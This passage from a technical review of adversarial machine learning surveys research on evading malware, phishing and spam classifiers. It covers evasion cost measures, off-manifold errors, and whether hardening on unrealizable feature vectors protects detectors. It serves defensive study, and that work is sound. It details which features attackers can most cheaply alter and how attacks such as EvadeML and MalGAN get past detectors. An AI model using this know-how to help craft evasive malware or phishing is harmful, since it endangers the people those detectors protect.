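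P(MEC ≤ *cmin*) ≥ *α*

This is true by definition, and it caps the median at *cmin* only if *α* is at least one half. With all 30 features, *cmin* was 1 and *α* was about 0.31, so the formula doesn't explain why the median was 2. It also doesn't rule out that another kind of classifier could do better, because *α* depends on the classifier. One that ignored the features that are easiest to change would have a different *α*, though it would probably be less accurate. The shared median of 2 is an observation about four classifiers on one dataset.

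Removing most of the features that are easy to change didn't help if one remained. Allagan and colleagues trained classifiers on eight features that mostly describe infrastructure but include the certificate. The median work needed for evasion was still 2, and at least 97% of the evasions that took the least work began with the certificate. When they also prevented any infrastructure feature from taking its fully legitimate value, 17% to 19% of the sites could not evade the tree ensembles within the limit, but every site could still be changed to evade the linear classifier.

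For surface features, the effort assigned to a change equals its L1 distance, since each step counts as 1. Most of the lowest-effort evasions used these features, so a plain L1 test might well have given a similar median here. The effort scores matter more when the attacker runs out of easy changes and has to make hard ones.

### Who sets the prices?

Chen and colleagues leave the ratings to a domain expert, and in their Twitter study they did the rating themselves. Allagan and colleagues tied their prices to the length of real campaigns, but they also grouped the features themselves. Neither team measured what spammers or phishers pay, and Allagan and colleagues call the translation into market prices an open problem.

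Some errors in the prices change the result proportionally. When Allagan and colleagues multiplied the surface prices by 2, 3 and 4, the median cost for one of the tree ensembles rose from 2 to 4, 6 and 8. A median of 2 is therefore meaningful only relative to its price list, and it would be a mistake to compare it with a figure from a study that used other prices.

Halving or doubling the prices of the infrastructure features left the median at 2, because the cheapest evasions rarely used them. The same was true of the semi-domain features. Random errors of up to 20% in every price didn't change the median either. An error in one price matters most when the attacker has no good alternative to that feature. Moving the certificate from surface to semi-domain raised the median from 2 to 3 with the eight-feature set, but had no effect with all 30 features, since the attacker could use other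 surface features.

In the test with quadrupled prices, a surface change cost as much as an infrastructure change and more than a semi-domain one, yet the same three surface features still accounted for most of the changes. Allagan and colleagues attribute the weakness mainly to the economics of the features, but this result suggests that the classifier also relied heavily on those three.

The riskiest assumption is that some changes are impossible. In the table for the Twitter classifiers, the classifier with narrow ranges was trained on the assumption that no spammer could make a high-rated change. Its average evasion cost was 0.099 under weights that also ruled out those changes, but 0.051 under weights that allowed them at a weight of 3. The second set also lowered the medium weight from 4 to 3, but that alone could have reduced the cost by at most a quarter. The cost fell by almost half,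 so in at least some cases the attack must have used changes that the developer had ruled out. The evasion cost of the classifier trained to allow for small high-rated changes fell much less, from 0.104 to 0.090.

The finding that some phishing sites have no evasion depends on a similar assumption. Few phishers can make a new domain look old within three days, but one who breaks into an established website immediately gets its age and traffic.

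Both teams searched among feature vectors without building any tweets or web pages, so the vector that scores as the least work may not match any real object. Adding up a separate score for each feature also ignores side effects. For example, Chen and colleagues score changes to the number of countries in a chain of redirects separately from changes to the distance it covers, although rerouting the chain would usually change both. The sum may then count one edit twice. Scoring the features separately may also allow a change to one feature alone that no spammer could make.

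An estimate of the work per sample also leaves out work that the attacker does only once. Pierazzi and colleagues describe their threat as "adversarial-malware as a service", in which someone builds the software and then modifies thousands of apps with it. Building it takes skill and time, but each additional app takes minutes, however many features change. Phishers who copy the same page many times likewise make most edits only once. For attackers like these, a tester would have to estimate the work in the whole operation and divide it by the number of samples that get through.

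## How classifiers behave on inputs unlike their training data

An edit helps the attacker only if the classifier misclassifies the edited sample. Training corrects a classifier's errors only on the training examples, so its output on inputs unlike them may be close to arbitrary.

### Weights that training never adjusts

Take a linear classifier whose score *s* is the sum of the features *xj*, each multiplied by its weight *wj*. Training lowers a loss *L*, which measures the classifier's errors, by repeatedly moving each weight against its gradient. For a single training file, that gradient is

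∂*L*/∂*wj* = (∂*L*/∂*s*) × *xj*

Without regularization (a penalty that discourages large weights), a feature that is 0 in every training file keeps its initial weight, because the gradient for that weight is always 0. Suppose the weight was randomly set to 0.3. Tests on similar files won't reveal that the weight is arbitrary, because 0.3 × 0 adds nothing to the score. But in a file where the feature is 20, the weight adds 6 points to the score. An initial weight of −0.3 would subtract 6 points, which could be enough for the classifier to miss malware.

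Regularization removes most of this effect. A penalty of (*λ*/2)*wj*² multiplies an otherwise untrained weight by 1 − *ηλ* at every step, where *η* is the step size. If *ηλ* is 0.001, the weight of 0.3 shrinks to about 0.11 after 1,000 steps, and setting the feature to 20 then moves the score by 2.2. After 5,000 steps, the weight is about 0.002 and the same change moves the score by 0.04. Starting the weight at zero would also work. A decision tree doesn't have this problem, because it cannot split on a feature that never varies in the training data.

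The same thing can happen with features that do vary. Suppose two features are equal in every training file. Their weights always have the same gradient, so training can change the sum of the weights but not the difference between them. If the weights start at 0.4 and −0.2 and a sum of 1 fits the data best, they end at 0.8 and 0.2. A file with the values 5 and 5 then scores 5, as it would if both weights were 0.5. But a file with 8 and 2 scores 6.8, and one with 2 and 8 scores 3.2, whereas equal weights would give both files a score of 5. The training data lie on a line, which is the data manifold in this example, and they provide no information about how the score should change at right angles to that line.

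Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that simple neural networks behave in much the same way. They assume that the data have *d* features but lie in a flat subspace that leaves *ℓ* directions unused. In those directions, the first-layer weights keep their starting values. At any point in the subspace, the gradient in the unused directions then very probably has a length of at least

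√(*kℓ*/(2*md*))

where *k* of the network's *m* neurons are active. If half the neurons are active and half the directions are unused, this is about 0.35, however many features there are. The length of a typical data vector, by contrast, grows with √*d*. With more features, an attacker can therefore flip the label with a change that is smaller relative to the input. Under stricter assumptions, Melamed and colleagues also prove that moving along one fixed direction, forwards or backwards, flips the label of any point in the subspace.

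The proofs cover only two-layer networks and flat subspaces. In an experiment with a three-layer network, smaller starting weights made the network harder to fool with changes that moved inputs off the data's subspace, but had almost no effect on attacks within it.

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) offer a different explanation, in which training uses the spare directions. They argue that training first brings the boundary between two classes close to the whole manifold, then bends it slightly so that each training image falls on the correct side. A steep gradient away from the manifold makes this easier because shallow bends are then enough. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, they found that the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few passes through the data and then stopped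 falling.

We can partly separate these explanations by comparing networks. Melamed and Caruana (2023) show in *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* that if the gradients off the data come mainly from random starting weights, two networks trained on the same data should have nearly unrelated gradients there. In their simplified setting, the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, is at most on the order of 1/√*ℓ*, where *ℓ* is the number of unused directions. For 10,000 unused directions, that is about 0.01. An evasion that relies on the starting weights should therefore rarely fool a second network. But adversarial images often do, so the starting weights are probably only part of the explanation. Shamir and colleagues call this transfer between networks the main open problem for their own model.

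### Measuring the distance to the manifold

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a dataset with a known manifold so that they could test whether adversarial images leave it. They took the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts and randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them. The manifold is the set of all images this process can produce.

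They then attacked classifiers in the usual way, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each adversarial image, they searched for the closest image that the process could have produced from the same letter and font. The L2 distance between the two is the adversarial image's distance from the manifold.

The closest image was almost always the original, so the distance to the manifold was nearly as large as the whole change, which means the change was almost perpendicular to the manifold. For example, if a change of length 5 had moved the image 3 units along a flat manifold, the image would have ended up only 4 units from the manifold.

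The true manifold is unknown for EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, so Stutz and colleagues approximated it around each test image with the flat subspace through the image and its 50 nearest neighbours. They measured the distance of adversarial images from this subspace and again found that the images left it almost perpendicularly.

Most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to any low-dimensional subspace, so the right angle is weaker evidence than it seems. The letter images have 784 pixels, but the manifold for a given letter and font has only six dimensions. A random change to an image would typically move it away from a flat six-dimensional manifold by about 99.6% of the change's length. For a 50-dimensional manifold, the figure is about 97%. These experiments therefore establish that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but a random change that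 had no effect on the classifier's output would leave it at almost the same angle.

Shamir and colleagues tested more directly which part of an adversarial change affects the classifier's output. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, and split each change into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. In their examples, the perpendicular part alone almost flipped the label. The part along the manifold barely affected the output, but it was also much smaller. Attacks forced to stay on the manifold could still succeed, but they needed considerably larger changes.

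Stutz and colleagues also found errors on the manifold, by altering the settings that generate an image instead of its pixels. They regard these as the kind of mistakes that a test set measures. As they increased the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, test errors and on-manifold errors both became less frequent, but attacks that changed pixels directly succeeded about as often as before. If the same holds for malware, collecting more files of the usual kind would make a detector more accurate without protecting it against samples far from those files.

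### Errors that no random test finds

*Adversarial Spheres*, an experiment with an artificial dataset, shows that a classifier can have errors that are on the data manifold and very close to most of its data. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) generated points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. The two spheres are the manifold, so it is known exactly and doesn't have to be approximated.

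After training on 50 million points, a neural network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. But a gradient-guided attack that moved a point along its own sphere did find errors. On the inner sphere, the nearest error the attack found was on average 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

This is partly a matter of geometry. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues prove that if a classifier gets a fraction *μ* of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

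Φ⁻¹(1 − *μ*)/√*n*

where *n* is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% puts the nearest error at most about 0.10 away on average. An error rate of one in a million raises the limit only to about 0.21, so making the classifier 10,000 times more accurate roughly doubles it. The bound holds for any classifier, however the errors are arranged.

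The errors aren't inevitable, though, because a simpler model with unlimited training data learned to separate the spheres perfectly. When trained on a million points, it still passed a test on 20 million random points, but most of its 500 coefficients were outside the range required for perfect classification. The errors in the coefficients cancelled out on a typical point, but an attacker could look for a point where they added up.

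All points on each of these spheres are equally probable, so a drift detector with an exact model of the distribution would have no basis for flagging the errors. This matters for the proposal to discount improbable samples, because an attack may be hard to find by random sampling without being unusual in any other way. It is unknown whether programs have a similar geometry, and the attack found no errors in the experiments with fewer than 100 dimensions.

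### Different manifolds, different answers

For real images, researchers have to approximate the manifold with a model. Using two such models, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) report in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than others. One is a generative model, a network that turns a short list of numbers into an image. The attack alters those numbers, and any resulting image counts as on the manifold.

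Both columns of the table give the percentage of images that the classifiers still labelled correctly under iterative gradient-based attacks. The hardened classifiers had been trained on ordinary adversarial images.

| Images | Classifier | Attack on the pixels | Attack through the generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 3.9 | 10.7 |
| MNIST | Hardened | 95.5 | 15.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 5.4 | 3.4 |
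| CIFAR-10 | Hardened | 50.2 | 8.5 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet | Hardened | 38.9 | 7.2 |

The generative attack was far more effective than the pixel attack against all three hardened classifiers. Against the ordinary classifiers, it did slightly better on CIFAR-10 and slightly worse on the other two datasets, so the claim of higher success rates doesn't hold in every case. The comparison is also uneven, because limiting the generative model's numbers does not limit how much the pixels change. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting images can be far from the originals.

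Their second model avoids that problem by giving both attacks the same L2 limit. It treats changes along the directions in which a class's training images vary most as on-manifold, and changes along the directions in which they vary least as off-manifold. Attacks restricted to the 500 most variable of the 3,072 directions reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 12%, compared with 22% for attacks restricted to the 500 least variable. An attack that could use every direction reduced it to about 5%.

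But a flat set of directions is a crude model of a curved manifold. If the real data lie on a circle, their main directions of variation span the whole plane, so the centre would count as on the manifold even though it is a radius away from any data. Some of the attacks along the most variable directions may therefore have produced images that a camera could not produce.

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) also uses a known manifold, but with a harder task than telling letters apart. The classifier has to decide whether a curve in an image crosses itself. A program generates each curve from a list of numbers and can compute the correct label, even after an attack has changed the curve.

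A network trained on 66 million of these images was 98.75% accurate. Changing the pixels by an L2 distance of 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced its accuracy to 12.86%. Changing the numbers that define the curve left accuracy at 94.8% or higher at all nine attack sizes tested. The remaining errors tended to involve nearly ambiguous curves, such as ones that almost touch, which people also found difficult.

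Kindermans and Staats then added random noise to the training images, so that the training data included slightly altered pixels. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. This supports the idea that the network had failed because the altered images were unlike its training data.

The studies differ in more than the model of the manifold:

| Study | What counts as on the manifold | Result |
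|---|---|---|
| Stutz and colleagues | Images that a known process can produce, or a flat patch through 50 neighbours | Ordinary attacks leave it, but errors exist on it too |
| Gilmer, Metz and colleagues | Two exact spheres | Errors on it, close to most points |
| Shamir and colleagues | A flat approximation around each image, based on an autoencoder | Most of an attack's effect comes from leaving it |
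| Xiao and colleagues | Output of a generative model, or the directions of greatest variation | Attacks on it succeed often, even against classifiers hardened on ordinary adversarial images |
| Kindermans and Staats | Curves that a known process can draw | Attacks on it rarely succeed, given enough data |

If a model of the data manifold is too broad, it includes strange images, and many errors are classed as on-manifold. A model that is too narrow excludes some normal images, so fewer errors are classed that way. Shamir and colleagues note that their model may have too many dimensions, and some of the letters that Stutz and colleagues generated with a learned model were visibly malformed.

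A large move along the manifold may change an input's true class, in which case the classifier is right to change its answer. Xiao and colleagues relied on a generative model for each class to keep the label correct. Kindermans and Staats instead recomputed the label, and they criticize the two earlier studies with known manifolds for assuming that the classes never meet, since a handwritten 7 can be indistinguishable from a 1.

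The amount of data probably explains some of the disagreement as well. The curve classifier was only 89.35% accurate on unmodified images when it was trained on 32,758 images instead of 66 million. The malware dataset EMBER2024 has 3.2 million files, about a twentieth as many as the full curve dataset has images, and its correct labels are much harder to establish. Malware detectors are therefore likely to have more on-manifold errors than the curve classifier trained on the full dataset.

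### Starting from something outside the training classes

All of these attacks start from an ordinary input. Those in *Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) start from inputs outside all the classes the classifier was trained on, such as a photograph of a mushroom given to a network trained only on vehicles and animals. The paper defines an out-of-distribution input as one that comes from a different distribution with different labels. This definition is narrower than counting any input that is improbable under the training data.

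One study tested 11 networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. For each training set, it took starting images from five other sources, including the other two datasets, 10,000 photographs from the internet, and random noise. The attack then altered each image slightly to make the network assign it to a chosen class. A CIFAR-10 network labelled unaltered examples of these images with an average confidence of 0.53, compared with 0.99 for ordinary images. After the alteration, its average confidence was 1.00.

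Attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 network succeeded 100% of the time, whether they started from ordinary or unfamiliar images. For defended networks, the success rate differed greatly between the two. The table gives the percentage of attacks that made the network predict a randomly chosen target class. "Certified" means trained with a method that can prove robustness within a set distance of an input.

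| Starting images | MNIST, hardened | CIFAR-10, hardened | MNIST, certified | CIFAR-10, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the network's own test data | 1.5 | 22.9 | 0.6 | 15.1 |
| MNIST | – | 5.1 | – | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.6 | – | 67.2 | – |
| ImageNet | 97.2 | 44.9 | 72.1 | 23.4 |
| VOC12, another photo collection | 99.3 | 54.9 | 68.7 | 26.4 |
| Internet photographs | 95.4 | 46.3 | 58.4 | 19.8 |
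| Random noise | 100 | 87.9 | 79.0 | 29.1 |

Hardening on ordinary data thus gave little protection in regions the training had not covered. The certified networks still met their guarantee that the label stays correct near a given input. That guarantee does not apply to a picture from outside the classes, because such a picture has no correct label.

Unfamiliar images didn't always help the attacker. Attacks on the CIFAR-10 networks succeeded less often when they started from MNIST digits than when they started from CIFAR-10's own images. Success against the hardened CIFAR-10 network also fell when the attacker had to reach the class the network rated least likely, from 87.9% to 7.1% for random noise and from 22.9% to 5.1% for ordinary images.

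Sehwag and colleagues also tried two detectors for unfamiliar images. One of them, ODIN, treats low confidence as a sign that an image is unfamiliar, but the attack had raised the classifier's confidence. With a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary images, ODIN caught all the altered random noise but missed 69% to 82% of the altered unfamiliar images from every other source. It missed even more when the alterations were larger.

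Sehwag and colleagues added an extra class for unfamiliar images and trained on 5,000 altered and unaltered ImageNet pictures. This cut the success rate of attacks that started from ImageNet pictures from 44.9% to 7.4%.

In one experiment, researchers attacked Clarifai, a commercial content moderation service. They started with 30 harmless images, including digits and random noise, and used about 3,000 queries per image to make the service classify all of them as objectionable. An attacker could use such images to waste human moderators' time, which is a security problem even though nobody would mistake the images for the service's normal input.

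### From images to programs

Most of these measurements are on images, and several features of security data limit how far they carry over.

A program from an unknown malware family is still either harmful or not, and a malware detector should classify it correctly, whereas an image outside the training classes has no correct label among them. Unfamiliar starting points for adversarial samples are therefore a normal part of a detector's work. Testing on random noise is less informative for malware detectors than for image classifiers, because anyone can submit an image of noise, but a random feature vector usually corresponds to no program.

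In the example with two equal features, whether an attacker can leave the manifold depends on why the features are equal. If both record the same quantity, such as a file's size stored in two places, no attacker can set them to 8 and 2. If they count calls to two functions that programmers happen to use equally often, an attacker can easily call one more often than the other. The classifier's weights would be undetermined in the same way in both cases, and a tester could not tell from the training data alone which case applies.

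Program features are also often yes-or-no values that are mostly 0. Such a feature can't be set to 20, so an unwanted weight of 0.3 shifts the score by 0.3 instead of 6. To shift the score by more, an attacker would have to find and switch on many of these features at once, though a large vocabulary may contain thousands of rare ones. If a feature is 1 in only one or two training files, training does adjust its weight, but on very little evidence. Counts and sizes aren't capped at 1, so a single one can move a vector far from the training data.

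Categorical features may not allow small steps at right angles to the manifold. If three features encode a category, with exactly one set to 1 and the others to 0, changing [0, 1, 0] to [1, 0, 0] is always a move of √2 in L2 norm, with no valid values in between. He, Stevens and colleagues (2025) point out in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* that a norm budget therefore either severely restricts changes to categories or permits very large changes to numerical features. They show that standard attacks on census records produce vectors that visibly differ from the data.

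One attack on tabular data compresses each record with a generative model, changes the compressed version and reconstructs a full record from it. The researchers who proposed it measured its in-distribution success rate, the share of adversarial records that are statistically indistinguishable from the original data. Across six public datasets and three kinds of classifier, the attack produced far fewer outliers than standard attacks. Its performance depended heavily on how well the generative model could reconstruct ordinary records, so the choice of model matters for tables as it does for images.

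A related benchmark, *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), compares five attacks on eleven tabular datasets and scores how far the altered records are from the data's distribution. Neither that score nor the in-distribution success rate shows that a real object could have the altered feature values.

The malware results discussed earlier, from drift detectors and summary statistics of modified Android apps, don't show how often evasive malware lies off the manifold in the sense that Stutz and colleagues measured. Measuring that requires knowing or modelling the set of vectors that working programs can have, and nobody in those studies did either.

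Melamed and Caruana used the theory to explain the decisions of a security classifier that detects malicious scripts in PowerShell, a language administrators use to manage Windows computers. They trained several copies of the classifier from different random starts and looked for words in a script on which the copies' gradients agreed, after discarding those with unusually large gradients. On one malicious script, picking the words with the largest gradients highlighted routine network settings, while their method highlighted the commands that download code and run it.

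They did not test any evasions, but a tester could likewise compare copies of a detector trained from different random starts. If an altered sample fools only one copy, the error probably comes from that copy's random start. If it fools all of them, the cause is more likely to be in the data or the features, and retraining from a new start won't remove it. An attacker who can query the deployed copy could use either kind of error, as long as some working program produces the altered sample's feature vector.

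## Does training on unrealizable samples protect against working attacks?

A feature vector that no program can have is useless to an attacker, but a developer may be able to use it to train a better detector, with much less effort than using working malware would take. Retraining on a broken program did not help in the six-feature example, but studies of real detectors have found anything from no benefit to complete protection.

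### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training consists of two nested problems. For each training sample, an attack looks for the permitted change that increases the classifier's error the most. The developer then adjusts the classifier to reduce its error on the changed samples. Written as a formula, the aim is to find

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

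where *θ* stands for the classifier's weights, *x* and *y* are a training sample and its label, *L* is the loss, and E is the average over the training data. *S* is the set of permitted changes. Nothing in the formula requires *S* to match what an attacker can do to a real file.

If *S* covered every working attack and the hardened classifier made no errors on *S*, no working attack would evade it. In practice, the attack tries only some of the changes in *S*. A very large *S* can also make the classifier flag harmless programs, because it has to treat so many vectors as malicious.

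Dyrmishi and colleagues distinguish three ways of training on altered samples. In full adversarial training, the developer generates new altered samples throughout training, which takes 8 to 10 times as much computation as ordinary training. Adversarial retraining adds a batch of altered samples to the training set and trains the classifier again. Adversarial fine-tuning starts with ordinary training and then continues on altered samples only.

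Realistic samples can take prohibitively long to produce. On Windows malware, Dyrmishi and colleagues needed an average of 0.002 seconds to edit a vector and 45.3 seconds to produce an altered file and check that it still worked. At those speeds, a million edited vectors would take about half an hour, while a million working files would take almost a year and a half.

To test whether unrealizable samples can replace working attacks in training, researchers harden one copy of a detector on edited feature vectors and another on working attacks, then run a working attack against both. They should develop that attack from scratch against each copy, because a real attacker can adapt to the new detector.

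### From no benefit to full protection

Tong and colleagues ran this test on four PDF malware detectors. Two of them, SL2013 and Hidost, are structure-based, with features that record the paths to objects inside the document. The other two are content-based versions of the PDFRate detector, with 135 features such as file size and keyword counts. PDFRate-R uses the feature values themselves, while PDFRate-B records only whether each value is zero.

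The working attack, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a real PDF. It runs the variants in a sandbox to check that they are still malicious, and builds on the most promising ones for up to 20 rounds. The feature-space attack instead looks for a vector *x* that minimizes

*f*(*x*) + *λ*‖*x* − *xM*‖²

where *f* is the detector's score, *xM* is the vector of the original malware, and *λ* determines how heavily the attack penalizes large changes. It alters one randomly chosen feature at a time until no single alteration helps.

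Tong and colleagues retrained each detector repeatedly, adding the evasions from every round to the training data. They then ran EvadeML on 100 malicious files kept out of training. The table gives the percentage of these files for which EvadeML failed to evade the detector. In the fourth column, the feature-space attack could not change certain features that malware needs.

| Detector | Not hardened | Hardened on edited vectors | Same, with needed features fixed | Hardened on EvadeML |
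|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
| PDFRate-R | 2 | 100 | – | 96 |
| PDFRate-B | 100 | 100 | 100 | Not needed |

Hardening on edited vectors helped all three vulnerable detectors, but EvadeML still got 38% and 30% of the files past the two structure-based ones. Tong and colleagues conclude that such hardening works for content-based detectors. Their evidence comes from PDFRate-R alone, since EvadeML could not evade PDFRate-B even before hardening. Reducing PDFRate's 135 numbers to yes-or-no values had protected it against EvadeML as well as any retraining did.

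Dyrmishi and colleagues compared realistic and unrealistic samples on three other tasks:

- For text, the realistic attack was TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, and the unrealistic one was DeepWordBug, which alters characters within words.
- For traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), the realistic attack was FENCE, which changes traffic features while respecting the rules that connect them. The unrealistic attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient within a norm budget and ignores those rules.
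- For Windows malware, the realistic attack was AIMED, which edits actual files and tests them in a sandbox, and the main unrealistic one was again PGD.

The table gives robust accuracy against the realistic attack, in percent.

| Data | Not hardened | Hardened on unrealistic samples | Hardened on realistic samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 5.49 | 9.34 | 17.72 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.56 | 19.20 | 43.21 |
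| AG News articles | 16.07 | 17.29 | 26.14 |
| Neris botnet | 0.00 | 100 | 100 |
| Rbot botnet | 84.85 | 100 | 100 |
| Virut botnet | 70.84 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | 76.25 | 76.83 | 95.24 |

None of the PGD samples for botnet traffic satisfied the known rules, yet training on them gave complete protection against FENCE. On Windows malware, Dyrmishi and colleagues also tried MoEvA2, a feature-space attack designed to obey a written list of rules. All of its samples did, but training on them left robust accuracy at 75.75%, slightly lower than with no hardening. Whether a sample obeys the rules therefore doesn't determine whether it is useful for training.

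Training on more unrealistic samples did not help either. When Dyrmishi and colleagues increased the number of malware samples from 1,500 to 6,000, robust accuracy stayed flat. Using four times as many text samples also brought no further gain.

The classifiers started from very different levels, which makes the raw gains hard to compare. Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, suggest dividing the gain by the room for improvement:

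relative robustness = 100 × (*Rh* − *Rv*)/(100 − *Rv*)

Here *Rh* is the robust accuracy of the hardened classifier and *Rv* is that of the original. By this measure, training on AIMED samples closed 80% of the gap on Windows malware, while training on PGD samples closed 2%. On film reviews, even training on the realistic samples closed only 13%.

The three tasks also differ in what "unrealistic" means. Dyrmishi and colleagues call the DeepWordBug samples unrealistic because they are easy to spot, although anyone can post a misspelled film review. A spelling checker removed 87.4% of the successful DeepWordBug samples, compared with 7.31% for TextFooler. On botnet traffic, the realistic attack edits features just as the unrealistic one does, and nobody in the study generated any traffic. Only the malware experiment compared feature vectors that may match no file with files that ran.

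### Features that the malware needs

Tong and colleagues say the results on structure-based detectors were poor because the edited vectors had no connection to what malware does. To fix this, they identify conserved features, which an attacker cannot change in isolation without stopping the malware from working.

To find these features, they deleted the objects in a malicious PDF one at a time and ran each resulting file in a sandbox. If the malicious behaviour disappeared, they replaced the object with one from a harmless file and ran the PDF again. A feature counted as conserved for that PDF if both the deletion and the replacement stopped the behaviour.

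Some features were dispensable in one file but needed in another, so Tong and colleagues pooled the results across files. They dropped a feature, along with any that depended on it, if the number of files where it was dispensable was at least three times the number where it was needed. This left 8 of the 6,087 features in SL2013, 7 of 961 in Hidost, and 4 of 135 in PDFRate-B. Many of them record JavaScript, which often carries the attack in a malicious PDF.

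Tong and colleagues then hardened the detectors on edited vectors again, but did not let the attack change the conserved features. Robust accuracy rose from 62% to 87% for SL2013 and from 70% to 100% for Hidost. The attack could still freely change more than 99% of the features, so many of its vectors may not have matched any real PDF. Keeping the few conserved features fixed was apparently enough to make the vectors useful for training.

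The six-feature classifier suggests why this might work. If the attack can't delete *m*, it has to add harmless components, and retraining reduces the weight on those components. Suppose each weight falls from 1.5 to 0.85. The malware now scores 4 + 1 − 3.4 − 1.5 = 0.1 even with all four components, so the classifier flags it. A legitimate program with *m* and three components scores 4 − 2.55 − 1.5 = −0.05 and still passes. Training on samples with *m* deleted had instead raised the weight on *p* and left the real weakness in place.

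Developers cannot find conserved features just by looking for the best statistical predictors of malware. When Tong and colleagues used a standard statistical method to pick eight features for SL2013, only three were conserved. A missing author name, for example, may be common in malicious PDFs because attackers don't bother to fill it in, but they could easily add one.

Relying on experts to choose which features to hold fixed was also risky. Holding only the JavaScript-related features fixed gave SL2013 a robust accuracy of 100%, but Hidost only 53%. A detector also can't rely on conserved features alone. A version of SL2013 with just those eight features resisted EvadeML completely, but it missed 11% of ordinary malware while flagging 4% of harmless files.

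The method has been developed only for yes-or-no features. It also depends on which malware the developer examines, because another kind of attack may not need the same objects.

### Direction, distance and overlap

Dyrmishi and colleagues propose two measures to explain when unrealistic samples help. The first compares the directions in which the realistic and unrealistic attacks change each original sample. They compute the cosine similarity between the two changes, which is 1 if both point the same way.

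The other measure, aggressiveness, is how far an attack moves a sample in relation to the distance between the classes:

aggressiveness = *D*(*x*, *x′*)/*D*(*x*, *xnn*)

*D* is the L2 distance, *x* the original sample, and *x′* the altered one. *xnn* is the original sample closest to *x* that belongs to the attacker's target class and that the classifier labels correctly. If a piece of malware is 10 units from the nearest such harmless file and the attack moves it 5 units, the aggressiveness is 0.5.

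The last column below is the gain from unrealistic samples as a percentage of the gain from realistic ones, calculated from the robust accuracies above.

| Data | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, unrealistic | Aggressiveness, realistic | Share of the gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 31 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 24 |
| Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 100 |
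| Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 100 |
| Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 100 |
| Windows malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | 3 |

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that unrealistic samples help if they resemble realistic ones in direction and aggressiveness. This fits the malware result, where the two kinds of sample differ greatly on both measures. It doesn't explain why hardening worked so much better on botnets than on text. The cosine similarity between realistic and unrealistic samples is almost the same for film reviews as for the Neris botnet. The two attacks on film reviews are nearly equal in aggressiveness, while FENCE moves Neris samples about four times as far as PGD does. On these measures, the film reviews should have benefited more.

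The cosine similarities for text may not be comparable with those for botnets and malware. Dyrmishi and colleagues computed them from the feature vectors for botnets and malware, but from the network's last hidden layer for text. In that layer, all edits that turn a positive review into a negative one probably have to move it in roughly the same direction, even if the edits have little in common.

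Whether the two attacks exploit the same weakness may matter more. On Neris, PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, and FENCE changed only one other feature substantially. A detector that stops relying on that number would resist both attacks. On text, the TextFooler samples were more spread out than the DeepWordBug samples. Their total distance from their own centre was 72% greater for positive film reviews, but only 6% greater for inoffensive tweets.

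Bostani and colleagues also found that overlap mattered in their experiments on Android malware. They counted how often hardening and the attack changed each feature. In the cases they examined where hardening carried over well, the two often changed the same features. The smoothness of the classifier's decision boundary did not reliably predict robustness.

The malware experiment of Dyrmishi and colleagues doesn't show whether PGD samples failed because they were unrealizable or because they were so close to the originals. The PGD samples had an aggressiveness of 0.02, while AIMED's averaged 42.26. A few extreme files may account for much of AIMED's average, because the paper lists a standard deviation of 629 that probably belongs to AIMED, though it appears beside MoEvA2, whose average is 0.02. The researchers also had to compute the PGD samples on a separate neural network, because the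 detector was a random forest, which has no gradient. A fairer test would include unrealizable samples that differ from the originals as much as the working files do.

### Attacks that the developer did not train on

In the tests so far, the detectors hardened on realistic samples had an advantage, because they faced the same attack in training and in the test. A developer can't count on that. Tong and colleagues therefore ran five more attacks on the PDF detectors, and hardening on EvadeML often turned out to be fragile:

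- MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add, evaded most detectors hardened on EvadeML with every file. It never evaded those hardened on edited vectors with the conserved features fixed.
- A custom attack exploited a flaw in how PDFRate extracts its features. Robust accuracy was 30% for PDFRate-R hardened on EvadeML and 100% for the version hardened on edited vectors.
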